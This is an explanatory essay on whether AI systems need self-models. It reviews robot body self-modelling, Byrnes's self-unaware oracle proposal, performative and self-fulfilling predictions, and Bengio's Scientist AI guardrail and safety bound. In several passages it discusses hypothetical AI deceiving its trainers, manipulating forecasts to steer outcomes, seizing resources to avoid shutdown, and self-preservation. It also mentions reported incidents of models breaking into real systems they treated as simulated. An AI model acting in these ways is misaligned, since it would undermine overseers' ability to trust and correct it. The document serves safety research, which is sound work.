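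The robot found the correct arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that moved at random. The researchers used the best model to design 30 ways of walking, and the physical robot clearly tended to move forward, though not exactly as predicted. They then removed part of a leg. The robot resumed modelling, now adjusting only the sizes of its limbs, and estimated the length of the damaged leg, which was 9.7 centimetres, with an average error of 2.2 centimetres. The average errors for the versions that moved at random were 4.6 and 5.6 centimetres. The robot used its corrected model to find a new gait and continued moving.

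Each candidate body in this system is a set of limbs and joints, so it could not represent the search program or the researchers who removed the leg. But the robot did use a little information about itself beyond its body. It chose its movements based on how much the candidates disagreed, and this disagreement correlated with their actual error. The disagreement is a rudimentary policy self-model because it carries information about the system's own likely mistakes. The robot could learn its shape without using it, but did so less often.

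### Learning a body from cameras

The 2006 software could describe a body only as an arrangement of limbs. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, used a network that can represent any shape. Given a point in space and the four joint angles of a robot arm, the network predicts the distance from that point to the arm's surface. They trained it on 7,888 random poses of a real arm, recorded with five depth cameras at about eight seconds per pose. Its predictions were accurate to about one percent of the workspace.

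To make the arm touch a ball, a program starts from thousands of possible poses and adjusts the joint angles until the predicted distance between the arm and the ball is zero. To avoid an obstacle, a standard path planner rejects any pose in which the network predicts that part of the arm would be inside the obstacle. In 100 simulated tasks, this method produced 95 paths that it predicted would be free of collisions, and 92 of those paths were collision-free.

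The researchers also damaged the arm by disconnecting a motor, which left one joint stuck at 90 degrees. The software searched for the joint angles that best explained the arm's observed shape. One joint came out near 90 degrees whatever the command, which identified the broken motor. When they attached a plastic stick instead, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the software identified a change in shape. The network needed 50 new examples and about eight minutes of retraining to describe the altered arm. The retraining changed what the network computed, but nothing in its inputs or outputs refers to that retraining.

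Instead of five depth cameras, which need careful calibration, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) used one ordinary camera in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They collected 12,000 small images of a four-jointed arm and kept 2,000 for testing. Their network predicts whether the arm occupies a given point and whether the camera can see that point. Software turns these predictions into a silhouette, and training reduces the difference between it and the real one. The arm used the finished model to trace a spiral and move around obstacles. After the researchers replaced one link with a bent one, training on new images corrected the predictions. The network had no information about who had bent the link or why, and would have adapted in the same way to a manufacturing fault.

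Hu, Lin and Lipson could measure error only in the silhouettes, which they acknowledged was a compromise. Such a measure can miss errors in position. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, Chen and Tan (2026) compared two models of the same simulated arm that produced images of nearly equal quality. The average error in the hand's position was 34 millimetres for one model and 2.5 millimetres for the other.

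Chen and Tan's own method combines images with a few external measurements of the hand's position. It produces explicit joint axes, from which a planner can calculate the hand's position and the Jacobian. On a real six-jointed arm, it predicted the hand's position with a median error of 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated conventional model. When the arm reached for targets without feedback, it was slightly less accurate than the conventional model, with a median error of 6.0 millimetres against 4.8. They didn't test recovery from damage. The extra information that improved their model was about the hand, not the learning process.

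Soft robots are harder to model because they bend everywhere and often have no joint sensors. In *Controlling diverse robots by inferring Jacobian fields with deep networks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 12 cameras to record each robot making random movements for two to three hours. Their network predicts from a single image how each point on the robot will move in response to each command, which amounts to a Jacobian for the whole body. A controller uses it about 12 times a second to find the command for a desired motion. A robotic hand reached its target pose to within 3 degrees at each joint and 4 millimetres at each fingertip. A soft wrist carrying 350 grams of added weights came within 7.3 millimetres of its target without retraining. The model contains nothing about the people who trained it, and it also leaves out momentum because the method assumes that the robot moves slowly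 enough to settle.

### Faster recovery from damage

In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) reduced recovery time to under a minute for another soft wrist. They catalogued 54 ways to cut or melt one of its actuators, the flexible parts that move it, and trained a network to compress any combination of these into three numbers. A second network uses those numbers and the actuator's change in shape to predict the forces and torques on it. Training used about six hours of recordings.

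When new damage occurs, the software makes one prediction for each of several typical kinds of damage and finds the weighted mixture that best fits a few seconds of measurements. This cut the error in predicted forces by 90%, and the wrist could then trace a contour again after cuts, burns and repairs with glue. The method treats repairs like damage, since both change how the actuator responds. The wrist's model therefore includes the change in response but not the fact that someone made a repair.

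For some tasks, even an explicit body model is optional. Avtges and colleagues also describe robots that recover without one, by searching directly for behaviour that works. These methods can perform very well on a well-defined task, but they don't give the robot a model it can use to sense forces.

### Picking out one's own body

Most of these experiments put a single robot in front of the camera, so the software never had to work out which body to model. By contrast, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, filmed a 29-jointed humanoid beside a person and trained a network to match the robot's joint angles to one of the two silhouettes. The network could use only timing, because the robot's joint angles fit its own silhouette at that moment and probably don't fit silhouettes from other moments. After training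 on 25,667 frames from these scenes, with some held back for testing, the network identified the robot's silhouette more than 99.5% of the time. A version trained on simulated scenes with two identical robots did equally well.

A second network learned the robot's three-dimensional shape from the chosen silhouettes. Using this network, the robot brought its hand within 10 centimetres of a target in 44 of 50 attempts and reached through a hole in a board in 10 of 14. Chen, Gao and colleagues define the self as the visible body whose shape changes in step with the robot's internal state. By that definition, a robot can have a self without any representation of the program that moves it.

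On the same matching task, two large general-purpose models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose correctly between 43% and 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The comparison is a little unfair, since neither model had practised with this robot. But *Know Your Body* (Lou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a consistent result for a robot that a general-purpose model did control. GPT6 directed an arm through four tasks, including writing a digit and pouring water. It completed 4 of 16 attempts on its own and 12 with access to a separate body model built from one recording of an unrelated task. The body model supplied facts that GPT6's general knowledge had not, such as how the camera's view shifts as the arm moves and where the tip of a held pen is, and it didn't need that general knowledge to do so.

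### "Self-aware" robots in the press

Press coverage of this research often makes it sound much closer to situational awareness than it is. The trade magazine The Engineer headlined its report on the 2006 robot "The conscious robot". An article on the Columbia Engineering website called one of Lipson's later robots self-aware. Popular Science's *Like babies and dancers, this robot learns from studying itself* repeated the researchers' phrase "kinematic self-awareness", and MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself* credited the system of Li and colleagues with "a kind of bodily self-awareness".

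The technical papers use narrower terms. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) defines a robot self-model as a representation of the robot's "physical shape and structure". Avtges and colleagues call self-modelling an extension of system identification, the long-established practice of fitting a mathematical model to a machine's measured responses.

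Situational awareness concerns a system's training and testing rather than its shape, so a model of the body does not amount to it. Given the same joint angles, the network of Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues outputs the same distances in a test as it would in a factory, because it has no input that distinguishes the two settings.

### Narrow tasks and short horizons

The main objection is that these robots do very little. They reach for a ball, trace a shape or walk across a rug, and each job takes seconds or minutes. Engineers choose the goal, write the planner and decide what data the network sees. A network that learns distances from random arm movements has no use for facts about its designers and no way to obtain them. Its ignorance is therefore weak evidence about whether a more capable system, with richer data and harder problems, would also model only its body.

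The objection can be partly answered. The robots went from a four-jointed arm in 2021 to a 29-jointed humanoid in 2026, but their self-models still described only their bodies. Lipson told Columbia Engineering that more complex machines need a self-model more, because they can't guess their way through the future. That is true of bodies with many joints, but it gives no reason to add facts about training to the self-model.

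But besides having a more complicated body, a general-purpose robot would have to work for longer and choose among more varied tasks, and the experiments offer almost no evidence about either. The humanoid's model contains no physics, so the researchers had to hold the robot up while it copied a person's movements. Chen and Tan leave stability over long periods of operation to future work. In Columbia Engineering's announcement of the 2025 work, Lipson said he wanted robots to be able to picture their own futures. Over a long job, that might include predicting their own later decisions, which none of these body models does.

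The experiment by Lou and colleagues also shows one way robots are becoming more general. The body model still covers only the arm and its tools, but the planner is a general-purpose language model, and such models already have considerable situational awareness. A designer who wants a robot without that awareness would need a planner that lacks it. These experiments test only planners with narrow, fixed jobs and one planner trained on far more than robotics.

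## The view that a predictor without a body needs no self-model

According to the second step of the control argument, an agent is part of the system it steers. A system that only predicts seems different. A weather model trained on a century of records cannot change those records, so information about itself would not help it predict them.

In 2019, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes based a proposal on this difference. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a system that learns to predict missing pieces of a huge body of data, perhaps the whole internet, from the pieces around them. As it learns, it builds a world model that people can query. Byrnes calls the system self-unaware if this model gives no special status to the system, its parts or its effects.

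### How the oracle would work

Byrnes had three examples in mind. The first is an imaginary computer with unlimited power that runs Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every program capable of producing the data and favours the shorter ones. The second is a distant descendant of the language model GPT-2. The third is an algorithm that loosely resembles the human neocortex, building small predictive models and then learning which of them apply in which order. The resemblance has to be loose because a real neocortex can learn about itself, for instance by moving muscles and observing the results.

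A self-unaware system could still have plenty of information about itself. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that an AI project was using that supercomputer. But it wouldn't conclude that it was the AI in question, because nothing in its world model would stand for "me". Byrnes argues that no amount of third-person information produces a first-person perspective, and compares this to Hume's claim that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is".

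People could not ask this system for help directly, because it would not represent itself as having an output. Byrnes would instead write ordinary interface software to search the world model. To find a cure for cancer, the software would request the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one within ten years. The output might describe a scientist who combines immune therapy X with blood therapy Y, and people could then try that combination. They could also use the system to improve its own design, by describing it in the third person and asking how scientists might make it better.

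Some of these scenarios could be dangerous. Byrnes imagines one in which a treatment starts a plague and the oracle omits the plague as an irrelevant detail. He would check for this with follow-up questions about side effects and lifespan, and he expects the answers to be imperfect but not manipulative. To him, manipulation and self-preservation seem out of the question for a system that does not know it is a physical computation.

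### Optimisation inside the program and through the world

In the comments on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Byrnes explained this confidence by distinguishing two descriptions of a running program. In "Algorithm Land", the program sorts a list or evaluates a chess position. In the "Real World", transistors switch on and off. Both descriptions are true, but an event can be important in one and trivial in the other. A brilliant chess move is just another pattern of switching in the Real World. If the computer's memory gave off radio signals that manipulated somebody nearby, the event would be important in the Real World but a meaningless series of operations in Algorithm Land.

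Byrnes also distinguished trial and error from foresight. A population of bacteria improves by trial and error, since useful mutations occur by chance and then spread. People can use foresight to choose a useful action the first time, because they expect its result. He thinks the classic AI disasters, such as a program seizing the power grid to avoid being switched off, require foresight about the Real World. That takes a world model and some knowledge of how the program's own operations affect the world. A chess program has neither, and the oracle would have only the world model.

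Chess is the easy case, though, and Byrnes set aside programs with world models when he drew the distinction. An oracle has a partial copy of the Real World inside Algorithm Land, and that copy may include computers, power grids and the oracle's own building. The safety case depends on the oracle never connecting the copy to its own operations, but the oracle predicts well because it finds connections.

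### Doubts about self-unawareness

In a comment on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, Rohin Shah doubted that anyone could prevent this connection. He argued that a system often predicts the world better if it knows that it affects the world. He thought the brain-like example sounded like humans, who are self-aware. Shah agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but he thought nobody knew how to build one or how to tell in advance whether a system would be one. The situational awareness of later language models partly supports his view, but developers also train those models to act as assistants, so they are an imperfect test of Byrnes's proposal.

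Byrnes withdrew two of his claims. He had written that any system is self-unaware if it takes an input, runs a deterministic computation and produces an output, because a correct calculation gives the same answer wherever it runs. Shah pointed out that a reinforcement learning agent can be deterministic too, and such agents are self-aware by Byrnes's definition because they represent their own actions.

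The other correction concerned Solomonoff induction. Shah had called it a special case because it is uncomputable but considers only computable hypotheses, so it cannot include itself among them. Byrnes realised that this doesn't settle the matter, because the imaginary computer selects a program to make the predictions, and it is not obvious whether that program would be self-unaware. The same problem arises in ordinary machine learning. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, is a fairly simple algorithm without a self-model, but developers can't infer from this what the resulting network represents.

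Other commenters thought the danger didn't depend on self-awareness. Evolution is not aware of anything, yet it produces organisms that preserve themselves. Similarly, if some oracles happened to give answers that made their owners less likely to shut them down, those oracles would last longer and engineers might copy them. Byrnes replied that engineers also copy the features they like from one camera to the next, and nobody worries about that. The commenter answered that cameras don't learn.

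One commenter denied that there is a real boundary between Algorithm Land and the Real World. The commenter recalled a program that won a competition by claiming so much memory that its rivals on the same machine could not run, though it had no information about them. The commenter also imagined a program that tries only to fill memory with zeros. By chance, it finds a security flaw, then a network connection, and it eventually floods the internet with traffic to get more zeros. These examples show that a program can do harm without a self-model. But the commenter admitted that the second would take a lot of luck, and Byrnes had claimed only that harm without foresight is much easier to control.

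The same commenter suggested that an oracle might be safe if its data contained no trace of its own effects, but doubted that anyone could remove every trace. The commenter had worked for an advertising company whose anonymised data could still narrow a customer's identity to about three people. Byrnes preferred to leave those effects in the data and keep information about the oracle's own processing out of its world model. He thought this would be a software design problem, though he had only rough ideas for solving it.

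Even Byrnes did not extend the proposal to systems that act. In a footnote to his post, he conceded that a self-unaware agent would immediately start modelling itself and adjusting its behaviour to that model, unless there was a trick he hadn't thought of.

Byrnes revised the proposal about two weeks later in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019). He now thought self-unawareness was unnecessary and likely to make prediction harder, since it seems useful for a system to know how it came to believe something. He proposed instead that developers choose all the training data in advance, freeze the system after training, allow it only to answer questions, and ask only about worlds without advanced AI. He argued that training on fixed data adjusts the network toward answers that would have been right on past examples, and never rewards it for making future data easier to predict. He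 soon became less sure of this argument, and later added that he was no longer excited about this direction.

### A forecast that causes bank runs

Once people start using a predictor, its answers can affect the events it predicts. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts that he illustrated it with a bank run.

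Suppose an AI system publishes a monthly forecast for a large group of similar banks. The forecast p is the probability that depositors at any one of them will rush to withdraw their money. Some depositors read it and act on it, so the true probability of a run becomes:

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

The developers first train the system on records from before it published anything, when 10% of the banks suffered a run each month. It therefore forecasts 0.1. Publishing that forecast raises the true probability to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. The developers retrain the system on the new records, and it forecasts 0.18, which raises the true probability to 0.244. Each new forecast equals the rate of runs that the previous one produced:

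pₜ₊₁ = 0.1 + 0.8pₜ

The next two forecasts are 0.295 and 0.336. After t rounds of retraining, the forecast is 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.8ᵗ, which is about 0.457 after ten rounds and 0.495 after twenty. It approaches 0.5, the only forecast that stays correct after people read it, since 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The system needs no self-model to reach this result. It could consist of a single stored number, the share of banks that suffered a run last month, with no information about its forecasts, the depositors who read them or the developers who retrain it. Like the heater controller's running total, the number adjusts to an influence without representing its source. A stored value of 0.5 could result from weak banks or from forecasts that frightened depositors.

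This partly answers Shah's objection. The system would benefit from knowing that it affects the world, because it could then publish 0.5 immediately instead of understating the risk for many months. But retraining can eventually make the forecast accurate without that knowledge.

### Stable forecasts and high-scoring forecasts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people use a model with parameters θ, and ℓ for the loss, which measures the model's error on a data point Z. They then define two goals for a model:

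- Stable: θₛ minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D(θₛ).
- Optimal: θₒ minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ) when Z comes from D(θ).

A stable model is the best one for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest error when each model is measured on the data that its own use would produce.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the model's influence on the data is weak enough. When f is a straight line, as in the bank example, its slope must be between −1 and 1 for retraining to converge. Traffic forecasts might not meet this condition. If forecasting a jam with probability p made so many drivers avoid the road that the true probability became 1 − p, a system that started at 0.9 would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever.

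Stable and optimal forecasts lie close together when the influence is weak, but for the banks they are far apart. Let the score be the squared error, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0. The expected error of forecast p is then:

0.1 + 0.6p − 0.6p²

The expected error is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, so the only accurate forecast gets the worst score. Forecasts of 0 and 1 are each wrong about the true probability by ten percentage points, but their expected error is only 0.1 because they make the outcome easier to predict. These two forecasts get the same score, even though a forecast of 1 causes nine times as many runs as a forecast of 0.

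Changing the scoring rule doesn't generally solve this problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studied rules that reward honest forecasts when those forecasts have no influence. For every such rule, it found cases in which the only self-consistent forecast doesn't get the best expected score. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10. A specially designed rule can make this error arbitrarily small when there are two outcomes, but only by rewarding accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. No rule can do so in general when there are three or more outcomes.

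A predictor's behavior therefore depends on how it arrives at its forecasts. Retraining treats the latest outcomes as fixed and fits the forecast to them, which leads to 0.5. A system that chose its forecast to get the best score after publication would choose 0 or 1. To make that choice deliberately, it would need a model of how its own output changes events, and it would be acting as a controller. But developers could get the same result by publishing forecasts from many systems and keeping the systems that scored best, even if none of them had such a model. Byrnes's critics described this kind of selection.

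Retraining can also lead to bad outcomes. In Oesterheld and colleagues' own bank-run example, a curved response makes forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all self-consistent. Retraining moves any starting forecast below 0.6 to 0.1 and any above 0.6 to 0.9. A small error in a first forecast near 0.6 could therefore decide whether 10% or 90% of the banks suffer runs.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) extends the theory to models that strongly influence their data. Hardt divides the average outcome into a part that doesn't depend on the model, s, and a part equal to β times the model's last prediction. In the simplest case, if β is between −1 and 1, retraining converges to s/(1 − β). For the banks, this is 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, five times the risk before anyone published forecasts. Banks with an original risk of 0.05 and the same β would end up at 0.25, so the forecasts would still rank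 the two groups correctly.

Two rounds of retraining are enough to measure the model's influence. The bank forecast rose by 0.08 in the first round and 0.064 in the second, so β = 0.064/0.08 = 0.8. Anyone with the first three forecasts can then calculate the final value of 0.5. A predictor that found its own published forecasts in its training data could, in principle, do the same.

### The Predict-O-Matic

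In autumn 2019, members of LessWrong discussed whether a predictor might find self-fulfilling forecasts on its own. The discussion began with a story by the AI researcher Abram Demski about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine built only to make accurate predictions. John Maxwell thought that such a machine would by default model itself like any other object. He offered a prize for a clear account of how it could still go wrong, and later gave several answers himself in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*.

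One of them involves a predictor that has no information about itself but has learned that another machine's forecasts always come true. It makes its own forecast by composing a story about the future and revising it until the parts fit together. With the bank numbers, it might start with a story in which the other machine publishes 0.1 and the rate of runs is then 0.18. This doesn't fit the machine's perfect record, so the predictor changes the published forecast to 0.18, which raises the rate of runs to 0.244. The revisions continue towards 0.5, repeating the months of retraining within a single calculation. Maxwell later said this wasn't certain to happen, because fixing one part of the story can spoil another.

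He also described two predictors that have no information about themselves but learn each other's published forecasts. Each adjusts to the other, and together they may move towards a self-fulfilling forecast. So a predictor's forecasts could become self-fulfilling even if it is kept ignorant of itself.

Byrnes described a different failure in *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions* (2019). In his example, engineers ask a predictor to name a promising material for solar cells, then train it on papers about whichever material it names. If papers on pyrite are confusing and papers on hematite are clear, a predictor that looks ahead for the most coherent continuation might name hematite because the papers that follow would be easier to predict. A commenter objected that this would be a mistake, because a predictor that has just named pyrite should expect confusing papers about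 pyrite, and that gradient descent would discourage answers that predicted the next word less well, even if they made later words easier to predict. Byrnes agreed that the predictor's reasoning was illogical, but he expected practical systems to make such mistakes sometimes, as humans do.

Byrnes worried more that a predictor might work out its own situation. A system that learned from enough text would know what AI systems are and how people use them. If it also had some information about its own processing, it might notice that it resembles them. It could then infer that its answers affect its future inputs, even if they had never done so before. Byrnes could not see how to prevent this.

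### Asking about worlds without the predictor

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* had already addressed the risk that a predictor would have to predict its own output. If the oracle found a cure for cancer, newspapers would report on it, and it would learn about a famous oracle in Mexico. The likeliest way for someone to cure Alzheimer's disease might then be to ask that oracle, so the oracle would have to predict its own answer. To avoid this, Byrnes proposed asking how people with no access to an AI oracle might find the cure. Maxwell suggested asking for forecasts that assume people ignore both them and the forecasts of any other highly accurate predictor. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, most earlier work on this problem also tried to remove the predictor's influence, for example by having it predict worlds that it could not affect.

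For the banks, the question would be how likely a run is if nobody sees a forecast, and the answer is 0.1. The developers could keep the system's forecast at 0.1 by withholding forecasts in randomly chosen months and training the system only on those months, provided that depositors weren't still reacting to earlier forecasts. That forecast would be correct if nobody saw it, but once depositors read it, the risk of a run would rise to 0.18.

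This problem is much smaller in chemistry. A forecast can influence which reactions chemists try, but it doesn't change the yield of a reaction under given conditions. A predictor that deals only with compounds and yields would therefore have little influence on the facts it predicts, which is an advantage for domain-restricted designs.

Asking a broader predictor to describe a world without AI oracles doesn't remove the predictor from its world model. It needs some information about what AI oracles are to answer. The question limits how it uses that information, and its developers would still have to make sure it interprets the question as intended.

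### How a predictor could come to model itself

The second step of the control argument doesn't apply to a predictor whose outputs don't affect its data or the events it predicts. It controls no hardware, so it doesn't need a body model, and it has no later actions to anticipate. It might still benefit from a limited policy self-model, such as an estimate of its own errors, but the control argument doesn't show that it needs one.

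A predictor that publishes its forecasts becomes part of the system it predicts. The bank example shows that retraining can still produce a self-consistent forecast without a self-model. But publication also creates records about the predictor. If a predictor learns from those records, it may find a forecaster whose statements influence depositors, and it would need to model that forecaster for the same reason it would need to model a central bank.

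The system's easiest way to predict what that forecaster will publish may be to reuse the calculations that produce its own forecasts. This would amount to a policy self-model, even if nothing in the system identified the forecaster as itself. Situational awareness would also require the system to infer that it is the forecaster in the records. A predictor could forecast bank runs accurately without inferring this, but a system good at finding patterns might infer it anyway.

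## The view that self-knowledge is harmless without a stake in outcomes

A predictor could work out that it is the forecaster in its own records, but this is dangerous only if it would use the discovery against its developers' wishes. The robot in Hubinger and colleagues' grid example deceived its trainers both because it knew they were selecting it and because it cared where it would go after training ended. Domain-restricted designs try to remove the knowledge, while another approach is to remove the stake in outcomes, so that a system could know all about its training and still have no reason to mislead anyone.

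Paul Christiano objected to the behaviorist genie on Arbital, arguing that an AI that becomes dangerous once it thinks about people already has a deeper fault. His objection applies to self-knowledge too. If the laboratory arm's controller turns deceptive when it learns that engineers may retrain it, it must already have had a goal they didn't want, and keeping it ignorant doesn't remove that goal.

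Ignorance also has risks. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems that they wrongly treated as simulated. Those models had false information about their situation rather than none, but a system that cannot tell a test from real work has no better reason to be careful than they did.

### What the 2025 proposal said about self-knowledge

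The main attempt to remove an AI's stake in outcomes is Scientist AI, a design from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It would estimate the probability that statements are true. Researchers could use it to compare hypotheses, and operators of other AI systems could use it to check whether a proposed action is likely to cause harm.

The 2025 version of the design relied partly on the system's ignorance of itself and its situation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a machine with "no built-in situational awareness and no persistent goals". It argues that an AI poses the dangers of an agent only if it has intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. The design leaves out the preferences and limits the system's actions to computing probabilities.

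The 2025 paper also treats situational awareness as dependent on memory. It therefore proposes starting each query with a fresh copy of the system, so that identical queries get identical answers whatever happens in between. A hidden agent might still infer its situation from clues in a query, so the paper suggests leaving the AI out of the query or stipulating that its answer will have no effect, for example because someone will delete it immediately. A user could get around these measures by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next, carrying out the answer and feeding the results back in.

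A fresh copy has no memory of earlier queries, but it keeps whatever training stored in its weights. If the training data described Scientist AI, every copy could start with that information. A system without memory between queries could also meet Berglund and colleagues' definition of situational awareness, which doesn't require such memory. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a critical essay, counts the idea of an AI that predicts the world but cannot model itself among Bengio's "philosophically difficult claims".

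The July 2026 version of the design doesn't need that idea. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) let the predictor forecast the effects of its own published answers, and require developers to train it to do so correctly. They call the predictor disinterested because its training gives it no stake in which outcomes its answers cause.

### Marking claims and facts

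Language models learn by predicting text and may thereby learn to imitate the goals people express in it. To avoid this, the 2026 design starts with software that rewrites every source as a statement known to be true. The software records most text as a claim, along with its source and date. In one of the paper's examples, the Flat Earth Society's website states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and the software records only that the website made this claim. It records direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts.

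For every claim in the data, the predictor must also consider whether the claim is true. If a chemist reports a yield of 90%, a high yield would explain the report, but so would a careless measurement. The predictor weighs these explanations against the rest of its data. Users can then ask whether the yield really was 90%, rather than what a chemist would say. The predictor treats a transcript in which a chatbot begs people not to shut it down as evidence about what produced the plea, rather than as an example to copy.

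Bengio and colleagues specify what the software must do but don't supply a finished algorithm. They also rule out starting from an existing language model. Developers could fine-tune one as an experiment, but the safety argument depends on the predictor having learned only from marked data.

### Training towards a posterior

The predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that a perfect reasoner would hold after seeing all the data. The reasoner begins with a prior, P₀, that gives every possible causal model of the world some weight and favours shorter ones. In the 2025 paper's version, each extra bit in a model's description halves its weight, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. The reasoner then increases the weight of models that explain the data well. For a dataset Dₙ, the posterior probability of statement y in context x is:

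Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

The trained predictor, Q, approximates Pₙ. Its loss is zero only if it matches Pₙ on every query, so it can't pick a more convenient answer and still reach zero loss. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest, meaning that its answers don't depend on the effects they would have. An honest predictor can still be wrong if its data are poor.

For hard questions, a component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor estimates the probability of each and combines them. People can read these statements, which gives them some way to check how the predictor reached its answer.

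### Consequence-invariant training

In consequence-invariant training, the effects of deploying an output never influence which model the developers' training process selects. They cannot affect the loss, the adjustments to the weights or the choice among saved versions of the model. Training also cannot reward an output for its actual, predicted or desired effects. For instance, developers could not publish bank-run forecasts from many versions and keep whichever version scored best, which would favour forecasts of 0 or 1. They could add the resulting bank runs to the data for a later training run, but only as ordinary observations.

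The rule doesn't limit what the predictor may know. Developers can ask it how likely a run would be if it published a forecast of 0.3 and penalise a wrong answer in training, but they cannot train it with a penalty for causing a run.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version of the rule, which they illustrate with a number that moves one step left or right each turn. The predictor publishes the probability of a step to the right, and the published figure becomes the actual probability, within limits of 25% and 75%. A predictor could therefore steer the number towards 5 by forecasting that a step to the right is more likely whenever the number is below 5, and a step to the left whenever it is above. The mathematical condition rules this out by requiring the predictor to treat equally likely futures alike. If it makes a step to the right more likely at 3, it must make a step to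 the left more likely by the same amount at −3, but steering towards 5 requires making a step to the right more likely at both. The condition does allow steering towards zero, because the forecasts on one side of zero then mirror those on the other.

The ideal posterior satisfies this condition, but a half-trained predictor with lopsided errors might not. Bengio and colleagues therefore require only that training favour neither a predictor nor its mirror image. They acknowledge that this is hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and they have not yet worked out exactly how the mathematical version relates to the plain rule.

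### The guardrail

Ordinary software, which the paper calls a scaffold, controls whether the system releases each answer. It queries the predictor for the probability of a specified harm if the system releases the answer and if it gives no answer. The scaffold converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold.

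In the bank example, a predictor that models its own influence could calculate that publishing the self-consistent forecast of 0.5 would raise the risk of a run from 10% to 50%, which increases the log-odds by 2.2. With a threshold of 1, the scaffold would withhold the forecast.

An oracle that ignored its own influence would have forecast 0.1 and missed the danger. Self-knowledge is part of the safety mechanism in this design, because the guardrail can estimate the harm an answer would do only if the predictor can represent people reading and acting on that answer.

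The guardrail does rank some outcomes above others, but it does so in code that people can inspect. If several forecasts are self-consistent, the scaffold selects one by a written rule, such as taking the one with the least predicted harm.

### The safety bound

No real training run will reach the posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor along the way. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The posterior Pₙ is the judge of that increase. Their theorem states that, at every step of training:

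probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, all possible predictors are sorted into narrow bands with similar losses. R is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when predictors are random. C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction in any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

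The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is also at most C × R. It is harder to show that C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. The theorem assumes only that C is finite, and if C × R is 1 or more, the bound rules nothing out.

They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot could seriously harm the mental health of 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 risky replies to each. If 1% of predictors make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 10^−20,000. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same programme, likewise argued that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially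 small part of the space of possible predictors.

Bengio and colleagues offer the chatbot figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But we have much less reason to think R is tiny without something close to independence. A predictor that had learned one false rule, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could make all 10,000 errors together. They concede in the appendix that the estimate can collapse if the harmful errors follow directions in which predictors can vary widely while their loss barely changes. How often that would happen in a real network is an empirical question.

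The argument for a small C is that nothing in the training signal steers training towards dangerous predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. Researchers could test both claims by searching for dangerous predictors with a given loss. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not prove it.

A weaker result holds without the assumption about C. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches Pₙ, so the system becomes safe if Pₙ itself is safe behind the guardrail. But this result does not apply to the imperfect predictors that developers would have in the meantime.

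### What the bound leaves out

Even a perfect match with Pₙ might not be safe. Suppose each of ten answers raises the log-odds of a laboratory fire by 0.4. A guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would release all ten. If the increases add up, the total is 4, which raises an initial risk of 0.1% to about 5%. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that the whole series stays within the limit. They also assume that silence is the cautious choice, which would be false if people needed a warning.

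The bound measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so it doesn't cover hazards that aren't evident from the data. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, malicious users, hostile queries, deliberate tampering with the data or the prior, interactions between several predictors, or agents built on top of a predictor.

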